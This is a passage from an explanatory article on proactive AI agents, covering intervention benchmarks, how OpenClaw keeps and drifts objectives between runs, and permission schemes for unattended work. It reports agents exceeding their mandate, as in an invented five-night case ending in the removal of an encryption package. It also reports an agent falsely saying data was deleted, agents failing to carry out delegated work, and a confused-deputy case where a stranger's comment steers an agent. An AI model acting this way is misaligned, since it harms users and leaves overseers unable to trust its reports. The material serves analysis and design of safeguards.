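Similarly, a question can bring useful information only if some possible answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. Questions also take up the user's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents an interruption budget and tests them with simulated customers in customer-service and shopping tasks. Exchanges that contain only required questions don't count against the budget, but messages that mix required questions with others do.

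All these calculations need a probability, which the agent must get from somewhere. LookOut used a text classifier initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. A language-model agent usually has nothing comparable. In OpenClaw, the model can choose to stay silent by replying HEARTBEAT_OK, but the documented heartbeat has no step that estimates *p*, *B* or *C*. The model may take the downsides into account as it writes, or it may repeat a pattern from its training. Either process could produce a sensible change request at two in the morning.

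Bui and Evangelopoulos, who work at Google Labs, looked for the missing steps in the public documentation of five coding agents, including GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Claude Code's routines and Google's own Jules. They found none that documented silence as an explicit action or a meaningful cost of interruption. Only Cursor Automations gave even partial evidence that it learns from a developer's responses what to show next time. Companies do not document everything they build, and these products may have changed since the comparison in May 2026.

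### Proactivity is not autonomy

Bui and Evangelopoulos distinguish autonomy from proactivity, which product descriptions often merge. An agent is autonomous to the extent that it can act without supervision, and proactive if it decides whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. Tang and colleagues agree that the two are independent, since a system may offer unrequested advice without carrying anything out, or complete an explicit request entirely on its own.

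| | Needs approval along the way | Works without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| A person requested the work | A developer asks for an update and approves each edit | A developer asks for an update, and the agent makes, tests and merges it |
| The agent proposed or began the work | The agent notices an abandoned library and drafts a replacement for review | The agent notices an abandoned library, replaces it and merges the change |

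The dot's invoice for the unbilled article belongs in the lower left cell, which is easy to overlook. In the upper right cell, one precise request may lead to hours of unsupervised work.

Oh and colleagues use a finer scale, which they call intervention depth, for how far an agent proceeds. The agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or execute it without further confirmation. The right depth can vary within one job. A developer might let an agent edit the tests freely but insist on reviewing changes to the program itself.

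Bui and Evangelopoulos also propose three levels of proactivity. Reactive agents run only when a developer prompts them. Scheduled agents run at set times or on predefined events. Situation-aware agents watch a continuous stream of events, weigh benefit against interruption, can choose silence, and learn from each developer's responses. The middle level combines how a run starts with how good the agent's judgement is, so it is an awkward fit for an agent with a standing objective. The nightly dependency agent would be a scheduled agent, because a clock starts it and it has no learned policy about interruptions. Yet its decision to replace the date library meets all four conditions of Tang and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require learning or continuous observation.

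### How often simulated users get the help they want

Several benchmarks now measure how well agents choose work that nobody has requested. They have to count both false alarms, where the agent intervenes when it shouldn't, and missed chances, where it stays silent when help would be welcome. Simple accuracy is misleading because the agent should do nothing most of the time. If help is needed at only one moment in a hundred, a program that never acts is right 99 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting false interventions per hour alongside the share of real needs that the system met.

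In April 2026, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues released PARE-Bench, a set of 143 tasks on a simulated phone, in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*. The language model GPT-5-mini plays the user and has to move through the apps screen by screen, as a person would. The assistant watches what the user does and receives the full text of incoming notifications. While observing, it can only read, wait or propose something. For example, it might see a half-finished shopping list and a roommate's message about soap, and offer to add soap to the list. If the user accepts, the assistant gets tools to carry out the proposal.

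Averaged over four runs, Gemini 3 Flash completed 42.1 per cent of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 42.0 per cent. Claude succeeded at least once on 60.8 per cent of the tasks, but in all four runs on only 18.2 per cent. Luck seems to explain only part of the failure. If every task had the same 42 per cent chance of success on every run, Claude would have succeeded at least once on about 89 per cent of them, rather than 60.8 per cent.

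The models differed more in how often they made proposals than in their success rates. Claude made a proposal in 12.8 per cent of its turns, and the user accepted 78.2 per cent of its proposals. GPT-5 made proposals in 28.1 per cent of its turns, had 70.2 per cent accepted, and completed fewer tasks. Nathani and colleagues also counted how often the user set a proposal aside to look for more information, which they take as a sign that the assistant spoke too early. Users did this with 17.8 per cent of Claude's proposals, 23.4 per cent of GPT-5's and 74.7 per cent of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. These models are now at least a generation old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

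Proactivity-Gym, which Oh and colleagues describe in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, tests newer models over a longer period. Its ten scenarios each last seven to ten simulated days, and the user comes in three versions that differ in how much they delegate. In one scenario, a shopper named Jordan asks only whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent works out that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable, prepares a plan for the full purchase and arranges to check the stock the next morning. One version of Jordan wants to give approval before the agent even saves the plan, while another has already authorised the £160 purchase.

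Oh and colleagues tested nine models, each in up to three harnesses (the software that supplies a model's loop, tools and memory), for a total of 23 combinations. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for finding and doing useful work, at 65.1 out of 100. It intervened to the depth the user wanted in 52.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 39 to 51 per cent for the other models. When two tasks competed for limited time, Opus 5 chose the urgent one and deferred the other in 51.7 per cent of cases, while every other model averaged below 20 per cent. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because an agent that left the less urgent task for later without explicitly deferring it scored zero.

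Changing the harness changed the results even when the model stayed the same. Opus 5 handled the competing tasks correctly 41.1 per cent of the time with Claude Code and 62.2 per cent with OpenClaw. OpenClaw was better for timing but slightly worse for matching the depth that users wanted. An agent's judgement about when to act therefore depends on both the model and the software around it. The main tests ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Raising it to the highest setting increased GPT-5.6 Sol's score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9 but hardly changed its agreement with users about depth.

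Many failures in Proactivity-Gym came from agents doing too little. In tasks the user had delegated to the agent, 77.2 per cent of runs across all models ended without a valid attempt to carry out the work. For Opus 5 the figure was 46.0 per cent.

### Too early and too much

The newest large test, *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite error more often. It replaced the simulated user with human judges. Its 400 scenarios involved everyday needs, such as a missing item for a trip or a bill at risk of going unpaid. At selected points in each scenario, an agent saw the events so far, searched databases and files for evidence, and then either intervened once or did nothing. Twenty experts judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and they accepted doing nothing when that was the right choice.

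The results for six of the ten models, as percentages of all their responses, show what each one gained or lost by holding back:

| Model | Acceptable | Chose not to intervene | Wrongly did nothing | Intervened too early | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
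| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 56.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 14.8 |

Qwen3.8-27B acted in almost every case, so it never wrongly held back, but it made many premature and excessive interventions. The two best models held back in almost a third of cases, and this was wrong roughly a quarter of the time for one and a fifth for the other. Across all ten models, 61.2 per cent of the rejected responses were too early, too extensive or both.

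The results of HALO and Proactivity-Gym can both be correct. Most of the interventions in HALO only drew the user's attention to something, and 16 per cent of all responses changed the user's commitments or had outside effects. A model can be quick to send reminders and still hesitate to complete a purchase that a user has delegated. Unlike HALO's results, the Proactivity-Gym figure also covers only tasks in which the user wanted the agent to go ahead. In terms of Horvitz's rule, the models seem to set the threshold too low for speaking and too high for authorised action.

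HALO's absolute scores are somewhat uncertain because only one expert judged each response, and a stricter judge might have accepted fewer. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same expert judged every model on a given scenario. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the scenarios, though human reviewers checked them.

Both HALO and PARE-Bench found that better systems gathered more evidence before acting. In HALO, the proprietary models averaged 2.6 searches per response and had an acceptance rate of 63 per cent, compared with 1.2 searches and 48 per cent for the open models. In PARE-Bench, the leading models read about 20 items per scenario, compared with 9 for the weakest. This correlation does not show that gathering more evidence improves results, because stronger models may both search more and judge better.

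A broad responsibility also seems harder to act on than a specific aim, which matters for agents with standing objectives. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) tests this with assistants that watch video. The assistant either knows exactly what to help with or has only standing responsibilities, and the videos and correct answers are the same in both conditions. Assistants with only standing responsibilities had lower F1 scores, which combine the share of interventions that were right with the share of needs that were met.

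The same experiment shows that a single score can hide large differences between systems. With only standing responsibilities, the new system beat a rival called LiveStar by just 1.47 points, but it raised 0.18 false alarms a minute, compared with LiveStar's 7.65. Even the lower rate is about 11 an hour. Another system, Dispider, had even fewer false alarms, but its F1 was 1.09 per cent because it hardly ever helped at the right time.

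*MemoProAgent* (2026) tests assistants that combine first-person video with a year of personal memories. An assistant gets credit only if it speaks up when it should and stays silent the rest of the time. The tested models initially scored below 10 per cent. A system that searched an organised memory and then judged whether each result justified an interruption, not just whether it was relevant, scored about 38 per cent, and further training raised this to 42.4 per cent. Because the system changed both the memory and the decision about interrupting, the overall gain doesn't show how much each change contributed.

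### What simulated users leave untested

A simulated user doesn't get tired, lose a train of thought or have to live with the result. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out fatigue, emotion, multitasking and differences in how much people trust an assistant. In Proactivity-Gym, fixed rules decide whether the user approves a request, and a language model only words the reply. This keeps the experiment controlled, but it tests the agent only against preferences the researchers wrote down. HALO's judges are real people, but they read about someone else's trip or bill. Its agents also never face the consequences of an earlier mistake, because every checkpoint starts again from the original events.

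Oh and colleagues compared part of their simulation with the views of 30 people, 24 of them students, who read scenarios and imagined themselves as the user. Participants accepted correct help only 26.7 per cent of the time when it competed with their ongoing work, but accepted help prepared while they slept 97.8 per cent of the time, even though it needed correction in the morning. For the dependency project, this suggests that the user may prefer a flawed draft delivered overnight to a correct one that interrupts debugging.

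Trust changed quickly too. Average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had respected the user's wishes about approval stopped doing so, even though every task still ended correctly. It rose by only 1.27 points when the agent started respecting those wishes again. The language models that Oh and colleagues used as judges were more lenient, rating Claude Opus 5 at 4.6 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for clarity, even though it often didn't match the depth users wanted. A benchmark that uses such judges to measure trust could therefore give high trust scores to behaviour that people would dislike.

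There is little evidence from actual use. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research by Al Awad and colleagues in which adjusting the delay before AI code suggestions, in response to developers' feedback, raised the acceptance rate from 4.9 to 18.6 per cent over two months. Acceptance is an imperfect measure because an assistant can raise it by making only easy suggestions or by approaching people who tend to agree. Of the 13 benchmarks and studies that Tang and colleagues compared, only two measured outcomes for people, and neither followed individuals over the long term. One involved 12 participants for about an hour. The other covered 1,508 students for a semester but did not link them to their queries, in order to protect their identities.

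PARE-Bench, Proactivity-Gym and HALO also concentrate on personal and office tasks over a few minutes or days. The 42 per cent from PARE-Bench and the 73 per cent from HALO therefore cannot serve as estimates of how often the dependency agent in the running example, with its months-old objective, would choose well. Bui and Evangelopoulos outline a similar test for software development but report no measurements.

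Records from deployed agents also usually leave out the times an agent stayed silent when maintainers would have welcomed an update. An unwanted change request, by contrast, leaves a record of the mistake when the maintainers reject it. An agent that learns only from acceptances and rejections may therefore never learn when it should have helped. Tang and colleagues suggest choosing at random between intervening and staying silent in some real decisions, where this is safe and ethical, and comparing the results. A project could do this at little risk with draft change requests, but hardly with unreviewed merges.

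## Where the objective comes from and how it lasts between runs

An operator might write "keep this project's dependencies safe" in March and find the agent still following it in October, even though the model retains nothing from its earlier runs. Each time the software calls the model, it sends a block of text called the context, and the model works only from that text and its training. The objective lasts because the software stores it and puts it back into the context at every run, which is why an always-on agent includes memory.

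### What the model receives in each run

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe how OpenClaw does this with plain text files in a folder that the agent can read and change. If the dependency agent ran on OpenClaw, a run would go roughly like this:

1. A trigger starts the run, and OpenClaw opens a new session or continues an existing one.
2. OpenClaw copies the instruction files into the context. AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, SOUL.md the agent's personality and limits, and USER.md facts about the user.
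3. It adds HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist. Despite the name, OpenClaw includes this file on every turn, not only during heartbeats.
4. In private sessions it also adds MEMORY.md, a file of long-term notes about preferences and decisions. It leaves this file out of group conversations.
5. It adds the session's saved history, or a summary if the history has grown too long.
6. The model reads all of this together with the message from the trigger. It can also use tools to open its daily logs or search older notes.
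7. During the run, the model may change any of these files, and the next run starts from the changed versions.

Where an objective is stored therefore affects when the model receives it. If the operator put it in AGENTS.md, the model receives it every time. If a maintainer explained it in a private chat and the agent saved it in MEMORY.md, the model won't automatically receive it when somebody addresses the agent in the team's group channel. By default, OpenClaw also shortens any of these files longer than 20,000 characters, so an agent that keeps adding to its own instructions could lose part of them.

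According to OpenClaw's documentation, the last two days' daily logs are read at the start of a session, but Shapira and colleagues found that the software doesn't seem to load them. Instead, the standard AGENTS.md contains an instruction to read them, which the model may not follow. In their two-week study of six agents in February 2026, memory between sessions was fairly unreliable.

Ash, one of the six, told a researcher it had no memory of their conversation in another channel about eight hours earlier. The researcher pasted in a transcript, and Ash accepted it as a record of its own conduct and apologised for its mistakes. The transcript was real, but Ash might have accepted an invented one too.

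### What a summary leaves out

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The limit ranged from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens across the models in the Moltbook experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Shortly before a session reaches the limit, OpenClaw gives the model a turn, hidden from the user, to save anything important to a file. When the session reaches the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary. Details survive only if the model saves them or the summary includes them.

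Suppose a maintainer wrote, "Leave the payments library alone until Friday, because the bank is testing against it." A summary might reduce this to "payments library on hold", which is accurate but omits the end date, the reason and the person who asked. The agent may therefore still be avoiding the library months later. A summary can also turn a remark into a task. "Somebody ought to replace that date library one day" might become "to do: replace date library", and nothing in that note would show on the next run that nobody had asked for the work.

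It is unclear how often this happens. Wilson and colleagues logged each time OpenClaw summarised a session, because they suspected that summaries could cause sudden changes in behaviour unrelated to an agent's settings. They did not report a measurement of the effect.

Deleting a note doesn't remove an objective from the saved history either. When a researcher demanded that Ash forget several people's names, Ash removed them from its files and said the record was gone. But the current session still contained the whole conversation, and another researcher soon caught the contradiction. An operator who withdraws an objective has to remove it from the files and end or clear any session that mentions it.

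### Four sources of an objective

The operator may have written the agent's current objective, but a file on the operator's machine can contain instructions that someone else wrote. Nine of the thirteen agents in Wilson and colleagues' experiment used OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, which encourages an agent to have opinions and to try to work things out before asking. OpenClaw's developers wrote those lines, and an operator who never opens the file may not know about them.

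The software may also infer an objective from earlier conversation. OpenClaw has a feature called commitments, which looks for moments in a chat that call for a follow-up. If a user mentions an interview tomorrow, the agent may ask afterwards how it went. If the agent promises to follow up once something changes, OpenClaw may keep track of the promise. A heartbeat later delivers the follow-up. The feature is off by default, the operator can cap the number of follow-ups per day, and a command lists those still pending. The feature is in some tension with the default heartbeat prompt's rule against reviving old tasks.

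The agent may write an objective itself, for instance by adding a line to its checklist. OpenClaw's default files encourage this. The standard SOUL.md describes the files as the agent's memory and includes an instruction to update them. It also includes a request to tell the user if the agent changes SOUL.md, but this doesn't prevent the agent from changing it silently. Wilson and colleagues gave their agents no permission to edit SOUL.md because, in an earlier case, an agent's personality file had apparently changed over time.

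Finally, an objective can come from something the agent reads. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found in tests with simulated users that content from outside parties can steer what a proactive agent chooses to promote.

These sources become hard to separate once the text is in a file, because a plain text file doesn't record who wrote each line. The agent can't be relied on to identify them either. Flux, another agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues, mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy, and took about six minutes to sort out the confusion. A version history of the files, which records each change and the account that made it, would be better evidence than the agent's own report.

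### One objective over five nights

The following invented example shows how an objective can change when an agent reads its own notes. The operator's instruction stays in AGENTS.md throughout.

| Night | What the model reads about its aim | What the agent does | What it leaves for the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Keep the dependencies safe and the tests passing" | Updates a package with a known security hole | A log entry |
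| 2 | The same instruction | Finds that the date library's author has abandoned it | "To do: replace the date library, because nobody will fix future holes" |
| 3 | The instruction and the to-do item | Replaces the library with a few lines of the project's own code | "Fewer outside packages means less risk" |
| 4 | The instruction and the new note | Removes two more small packages, after which OpenClaw summarises the session | "Current goal: reduce outside packages" |
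| 5 | The instruction and the summary | Removes a well-maintained encryption package and writes its own replacement | "Encryption package removed" |

Home-made encryption is a notorious source of security holes, so by the fifth night the agent is working against the instruction it started with.

On the second night, the agent first wrote down an aim that nobody had given it. Every agent that plans has to do this, so it is not a useful sign that the operator's authorship had ended. By that standard, "run the tests before opening the change request" would also be an independent objective. It would be just as unhelpful to call the operator the author throughout because she set the agent up, since that would make her the author of an aim that contradicts her own instruction.

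A better test is whether the subgoal would lapse if it stopped serving the objective. The to-do item from the second night passes because it includes its reason. If a new maintainer took over the date library, the agent could see that the replacement was no longer necessary. The note from the third night is broader but still mentions risk. The summary from the fourth night gives no reason, so the agent couldn't tell from it when to stop. By this test, the operator's authorship ends with that summary, even though writing it looks like routine housekeeping. She could become the author again by reading the summary and deciding to keep it.

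The agent decided on the second night to replace the date library and did so on the third. An investigator who read only the third night's record would see an agent following a written instruction, and might assume that the operator had written it.

### Are such agents programmable personas?

Cheong, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agents Talk* that an agent on Moltbook is "more like a programmable persona than an independent actor". A person writes its configuration files (SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md) and so determines what it believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. The agent then acts within those limits. If it posts spam or scams, an operator may have configured it to do so, and the posts don't necessarily reflect any intent of its own.

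Shapira and colleagues found that getting their agents to behave autonomously was more like ordinary programming than one might expect, except that the instructions were in plain language. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, changing SOUL.md, the agent's personality file, had the largest effect on how agents wrote. An agent with an argumentative version used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as one with the default.

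But Cheong and colleagues studied 228,684 posts, not the files behind them, so they base their claim about configuration on how the software works. They concede that some operators may give an agent a lot of freedom, and that agents' interactions can have results that no single person controls. They also count MEMORY.md among the files that people write, although in OpenClaw the agent also adds to it, so their description fits the dependency agent well on the first night but poorly on the fifth.

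More generally, a person can write the goal and still leave the action open, as "keep the dependencies safe" does. Even the detailed checklist that Wilson and colleagues gave all their agents left room for choice. It set out seven steps for every session, including finding three posts that interested the agent, but the agent was to write a new post only "if inspired". Four of the agents had identical files and wake-up messages and differed only in their model, so the files can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 each posted in a single community while Claude Opus 4.7 posted in five and Qwen 3.6 Plus in six.

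This reply fails if the file determines what the agent does, and an instruction to install every published security fix at 2 a.m. very nearly does that. The comparison of models is also weaker than it looks because there was only one agent per model. Some of the difference may be chance, and the rest may come from training, which the model developers control. The variation shows that the files did not determine the behaviour, but it does not show that the agent weighed alternatives.

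The reply also doesn't answer the claim about where goals come from. A builder can decide how to mend a roof without having decided that it needs mending. Cheong and colleagues are probably right that a person wrote most of the objectives on Moltbook, at least at first. Even so, either the person or the model could have chosen a particular post, and an outsider who hasn't seen the files can't tell how much the files left to the model.

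### Agents without an assigned task

If the files supply the objective, one way to find out what the model contributes is to give it almost no objective. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* with six models: Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the model wrote a private note to itself, and the software immediately started the next cycle with that note and the earlier history. Apart from writing these notes, the model could only save and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and didn't start conversations.

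Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the model gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own behaviour. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 were projects, all three with Opus 4.1 were philosophy, and Grok 4 had one run of each kind.

One o3 run began with ant colonies. By the third to fifth cycles, the model had proposed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave both attractive and repellent trails. It then worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a test program it could not run, and found four errors by tracing the code step by step. In a Gemini run, the model predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it first read its notes about itself, and it redesigned the experiment to predict only the type of action. No model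 asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the session in any of the 18 runs.

The models chose these subjects, but the prompt directed them to be active. It told each model that it had no task and could do what it wanted, but it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it must proactively choose what to explore. Those instructions were a very loose standing objective, and they gave the model little encouragement to do nothing.

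The operator had some influence too. In one Opus run, the model dropped a line of thought after the operator challenged it, and later built its conclusion on a remark the operator had made about being mortal. Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 only 0.7, so the o3 runs are better evidence of what a model does by itself. The consistency within models is suggestive, but it rests on only three short runs per model. Szeider also set the models' randomness low, which tends to make runs alike, although Grok 4 varied even at the lowest setting. All the models are from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

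Shapira and colleagues found much less initiative in a more realistic setting. Their agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email, a chat server, and almost unrestricted use of their own virtual machines. An agent could have written a list of steps into HEARTBEAT.md and worked through it at each heartbeat. The agents rarely or never did this without explicit instructions, and usually asked their owners what to do, even though the owner of one agent, Ash, had told it to act autonomously. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed during the study, which may partly explain the lack of initiative, but the researchers saw no change after they fixed the setup.

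The two studies used different models, so comparing them directly is risky, but their different settings may explain much of the contrast. Szeider's software called the model again as soon as it finished, with a prompt that required it to choose something. The agents in the other study had owners who could answer questions, and most of what they did began with a message from a person.

In one experiment, two agents, Ash and Flux, did take up new aims. A researcher who owned neither agent told them to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and gave them a first question about how agents coordinate. The exchange lasted at least nine days. The agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a reusable skill, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. Nobody had asked for a protocol, but the researcher had supplied both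 the subject and the rule that kept the conversation going, so the agents came up with their own project within the researcher's objective.

A false alarm led to the experiment. Flux's owner had seen two agents replying to each other, apparently without end, and had shut Flux down in a panic. In fact, a user had been keeping the conversation going by stepping in every few messages to make the agents write more.

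## How permission is given for work done while the user is away

An agent with the objective "keep the dependencies safe" also needs access to the project's code and limits on what it may do there. The maintainers have to decide both in advance, because they probably won't be awake to answer questions when the agent is working at two in the morning.

On the web, people usually give a program such access through OAuth, a standard that lets it use an account on another service without the password. When a maintainer connects the dependency agent to the project's code host, the host shows a page listing the permissions the agent requests, such as reading or writing files. Each permission is called a scope. If the maintainer consents, the host issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent sends with every later request. The host accepts the token for those scopes until the token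 expires, and most tokens work for anyone who holds them.

### What a scope leaves out

OAuth can let an application act while the user is away. Along with an access token, the application may receive a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire, sometimes for months. Nightly scripts have long run this way, using their tokens only for the steps their programmers wrote. An agent with a standing objective can also find new uses for its token.

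Suppose a maintainer grants an agent the "read files" permission in March so that it can check the package lists. In October, a test fails on a file of customer records. The agent reads the file and copies a few lines into a bug report for the author of an outside library. The permission covered reading the file, but it did not specify a purpose, who may receive the contents, or how often the agent may read them.

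Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, trace this problem to the difference between an operator, such as "transfer money", and an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth scope covers the operator, so a user who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers in general. Narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", don't solve the problem, because every combination of amount and recipient would need its own scope, and some amounts aren't known beforehand, as in "pay a quarter of my balance". Users could confirm each call instead, but they can't do this while asleep, and Sharma and colleagues expect them to tire of it and switch on automatic approval.

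Permission can also become outdated. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a token's contents stay fixed once a server has issued it. The maintainer who consented in March may have left by October, or the project may have frozen its code before a release.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a certain amount. A refund below that amount passes the access check even if the company has suspended refunds that week or expects a manager to approve it. They describe the failure formally. Let *R*(*a*) be the service's check on an action *a*, and *I* the set of actions that the owner intends. The failure occurs when

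*R*(*a*) = valid and *a* ∉ *I*

A better access check alone cannot prevent this, because the service doesn't know what is in *I*.

Many organisations also don't give agents their own accounts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6 per cent ran them on shared keys. If the nightly script and the nightly agent use the same key, the code host's records can't show which made a change.

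### A standing delegation and a permission for each run

Kaul and colleagues propose AgentBound, a framework that divides permission for unattended work into two levels. At the first level, the owner signs a standing delegation that identifies the agent and sets its maximum scope, how often it may run and a final expiry date. The agent can't use this document to act on any service. It only lets the system issue a second-level permission, called a task delegation, at the start of each run.

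A task delegation lasts only a short time, so someone who steals one can use it only until it expires. It contains its own identifier, a scope no wider than the standing delegation's, and its issue and expiry times. Before issuing it, the system fetches the owner's current rules, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution, and records a fingerprint of that version in the task delegation. If the maintainers change a rule on Tuesday afternoon, the new rule applies to Tuesday night's run without anyone having to reconnect the agent.

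This resembles a refresh token, which also remains valid for a long time and produces short-lived credentials. Before work can start, though, AgentBound requires a check of any rules the owner has written since the original grant. OAuth lets a server reconsider the scopes at each renewal but doesn't require that check.

The effect of a rule change on a run already under way is less clear. Kaul and colleagues state that changes apply to later runs, but their system also looks up the active rules each time the agent proposes an action, while the task delegation names the version in force when the run began. If a run begins at 2:00 and a maintainer forbids an update at 2:05, the description doesn't settle which version applies, so a project that adopted the scheme would have to decide.

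AgentBound remains largely a design. Kaul and colleagues describe its components and a benchmark for testing them, but they report no experimental results and promise to release the code later. The only evidence so far is the argument for the design, without measurements of whether it prevents unwanted actions or how much it slows an agent down. It also depends on the quality of the owner's rules, because a fresh check before each run won't detect a code freeze that nobody has written down.

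### A permission for the dependency agent

The table below shows what a full permission for the dependency agent might contain. All the details are invented.

| Term | What the maintainers grant |
|---|---|
| Holder | The dependency agent, under its own account |
| Purpose | Keep the project's dependencies safe and its tests passing |
| Repositories | Write access to separate branches of the main application; read access to the shared test repository |
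| Allowed actions | Read security notices and release notes, update packages, edit code where an update requires it, run tests, open draft change requests |
| Actions that need approval | Add a package or replace one with another |
| Excluded actions | Merge changes, remove encryption packages, read customer data, contact people outside the project, edit this permission |
| Spending | Up to $5 a run and $60 a month, for test machines only |
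| Number of uses | No more than three change requests a run |
| Hours | 1 a.m. to 5 a.m.; each task delegation lasts one hour |
| Expiry | 31 December |
| Handover | Testing only, to one named agent, which may not hand the work on |
| Reporting duty | By 8 a.m., list every change, refusal and cost, and mark anything urgent |
| Revocation | Either maintainer, at any time; this ends the current run and prevents new ones |

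An OAuth scope for writing files would cover part of the "repositories" row and little else. The exclusions would have stopped the agent from removing a well-maintained encryption package on the worst night in the earlier example, which it did because it had gradually come to favour fewer dependencies in its own notes. The exclusions apply regardless of what the agent has written in its notes, as long as it can't also edit the permission.

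On a Tuesday, a maintainer adds a rule that forbids changes to the payments library until Friday, because the bank is testing against it. That night's run might go as follows.

1. At 2:00, cron starts the run. The permission system confirms that the standing delegation is still in force, fetches the current rules, including the new one, and issues a task delegation that expires at 3:00.
2. At 2:04, the agent finds two security notices, one for an image library and one for the payments library. Fixed versions of both exist.
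3. The agent updates the image library on a separate branch, spends $1.20 on running the tests and opens a draft change request. All of this falls within the permission.
4. At 2:25, the agent proposes the same update for the payments library. The objective plainly favours it, since the library has a known hole. The rule forbids it until Friday, so the system refuses.
5. The agent considers a longer set of tests for the image library, at a cost of $6. Only $3.80 of the night's allowance remains, so it leaves the tests for the maintainers to decide on.
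6. At 2:40, the agent writes its report, marks the payments library as urgent and stops. The task delegation expires at 3:00.

An ordinary OAuth token for writing files would have let the agent change the payments library that night. The refusal may not have served the project, because the security hole stays open until somebody reads the report. A maintainer who had foreseen the notice might have allowed an exception for security fixes, or a phone call to whoever was on duty. But the agent couldn't know how important the bank's test was, and the maintainer, who did know, had already decided. Here, as in the decision model by Tang and colleagues, the large expected benefit of an action doesn't give the agent permission to take it.

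Sharma and colleagues note that a spending cap of $500 doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. The $5 allowance gives the dependency agent no reason to spend $5. A permission sets the limit, within which the objective and the agent's judgement determine what it does. The nightly script could be given the same permission word for word, so the document shows who permitted the image library's update but not whether a model chose it.

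### Narrowing at each handover

Agents often pass part of a job to other agents. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a coding agent that hands a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. OAuth works well for a single step, such as the one from the developer to the coding agent. For the step from the coding agent to the ticketing agent, a server has to issue another token nested inside the first, and each further handover adds one more.

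The principle most proposals share is attenuation, which means that each handover may narrow the permission but never widen it. If *S*₀ is the scope the user gave the first agent, *S*₁ the scope that agent passes on, and so on, then

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ …

When the dependency agent hands over its tests, the testing agent might receive read access to one branch and permission to run the tests, with a limit of $3 and thirty minutes. It doesn't receive the dependency agent's permission to open change requests, because testing doesn't require it. Its permissions must end no later than the dependency agent's.

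Ibrahim and Li treat each handover of permission as a contract with conditions. One condition might be "valid only on secure hardware". Another might let an agent read an employee's email only while it operates inside the company's network. The system checks these conditions whenever the agent asks for access, so its decision can change after permission is granted. Ibrahim and Li built the scheme on top of existing access rules, proved that it has certain formal properties and measured the delay it adds on large synthetic data. Their results support the claim that such checks are practical, but don't show how well real agents would work under them.

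Attenuation doesn't limit totals. Suppose the dependency agent, with $5 to spend, engages two testing agents and gives each of them $5. Neither has more than the dependency agent had, so every handover obeys the rule, yet together they can spend $10. To prevent this, the amounts passed on must add up to no more than what remains:

*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ ≤ *M*

where *M* is the dependency agent's remaining allowance and *m*₁ to *m*ₙ are the shares. Somebody has to keep that running total across all the agents, which is harder than comparing two documents. The same applies to a limit on the number of emails or change requests. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and named limits on such accumulated use as one of the two main unresolved gaps. The other is enforcement while an agent runs.

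They also warn of what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. A stranger who can comment on the project but not change its code might write, "Please update to this version of the date library." If the dependency agent obeys, the stranger has in effect used the agent's write access. This can happen even when every permission in the chain is valid, because attenuation limits what each agent may do but doesn't control whose requests it acts on.

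### Permission for one task or one purchase

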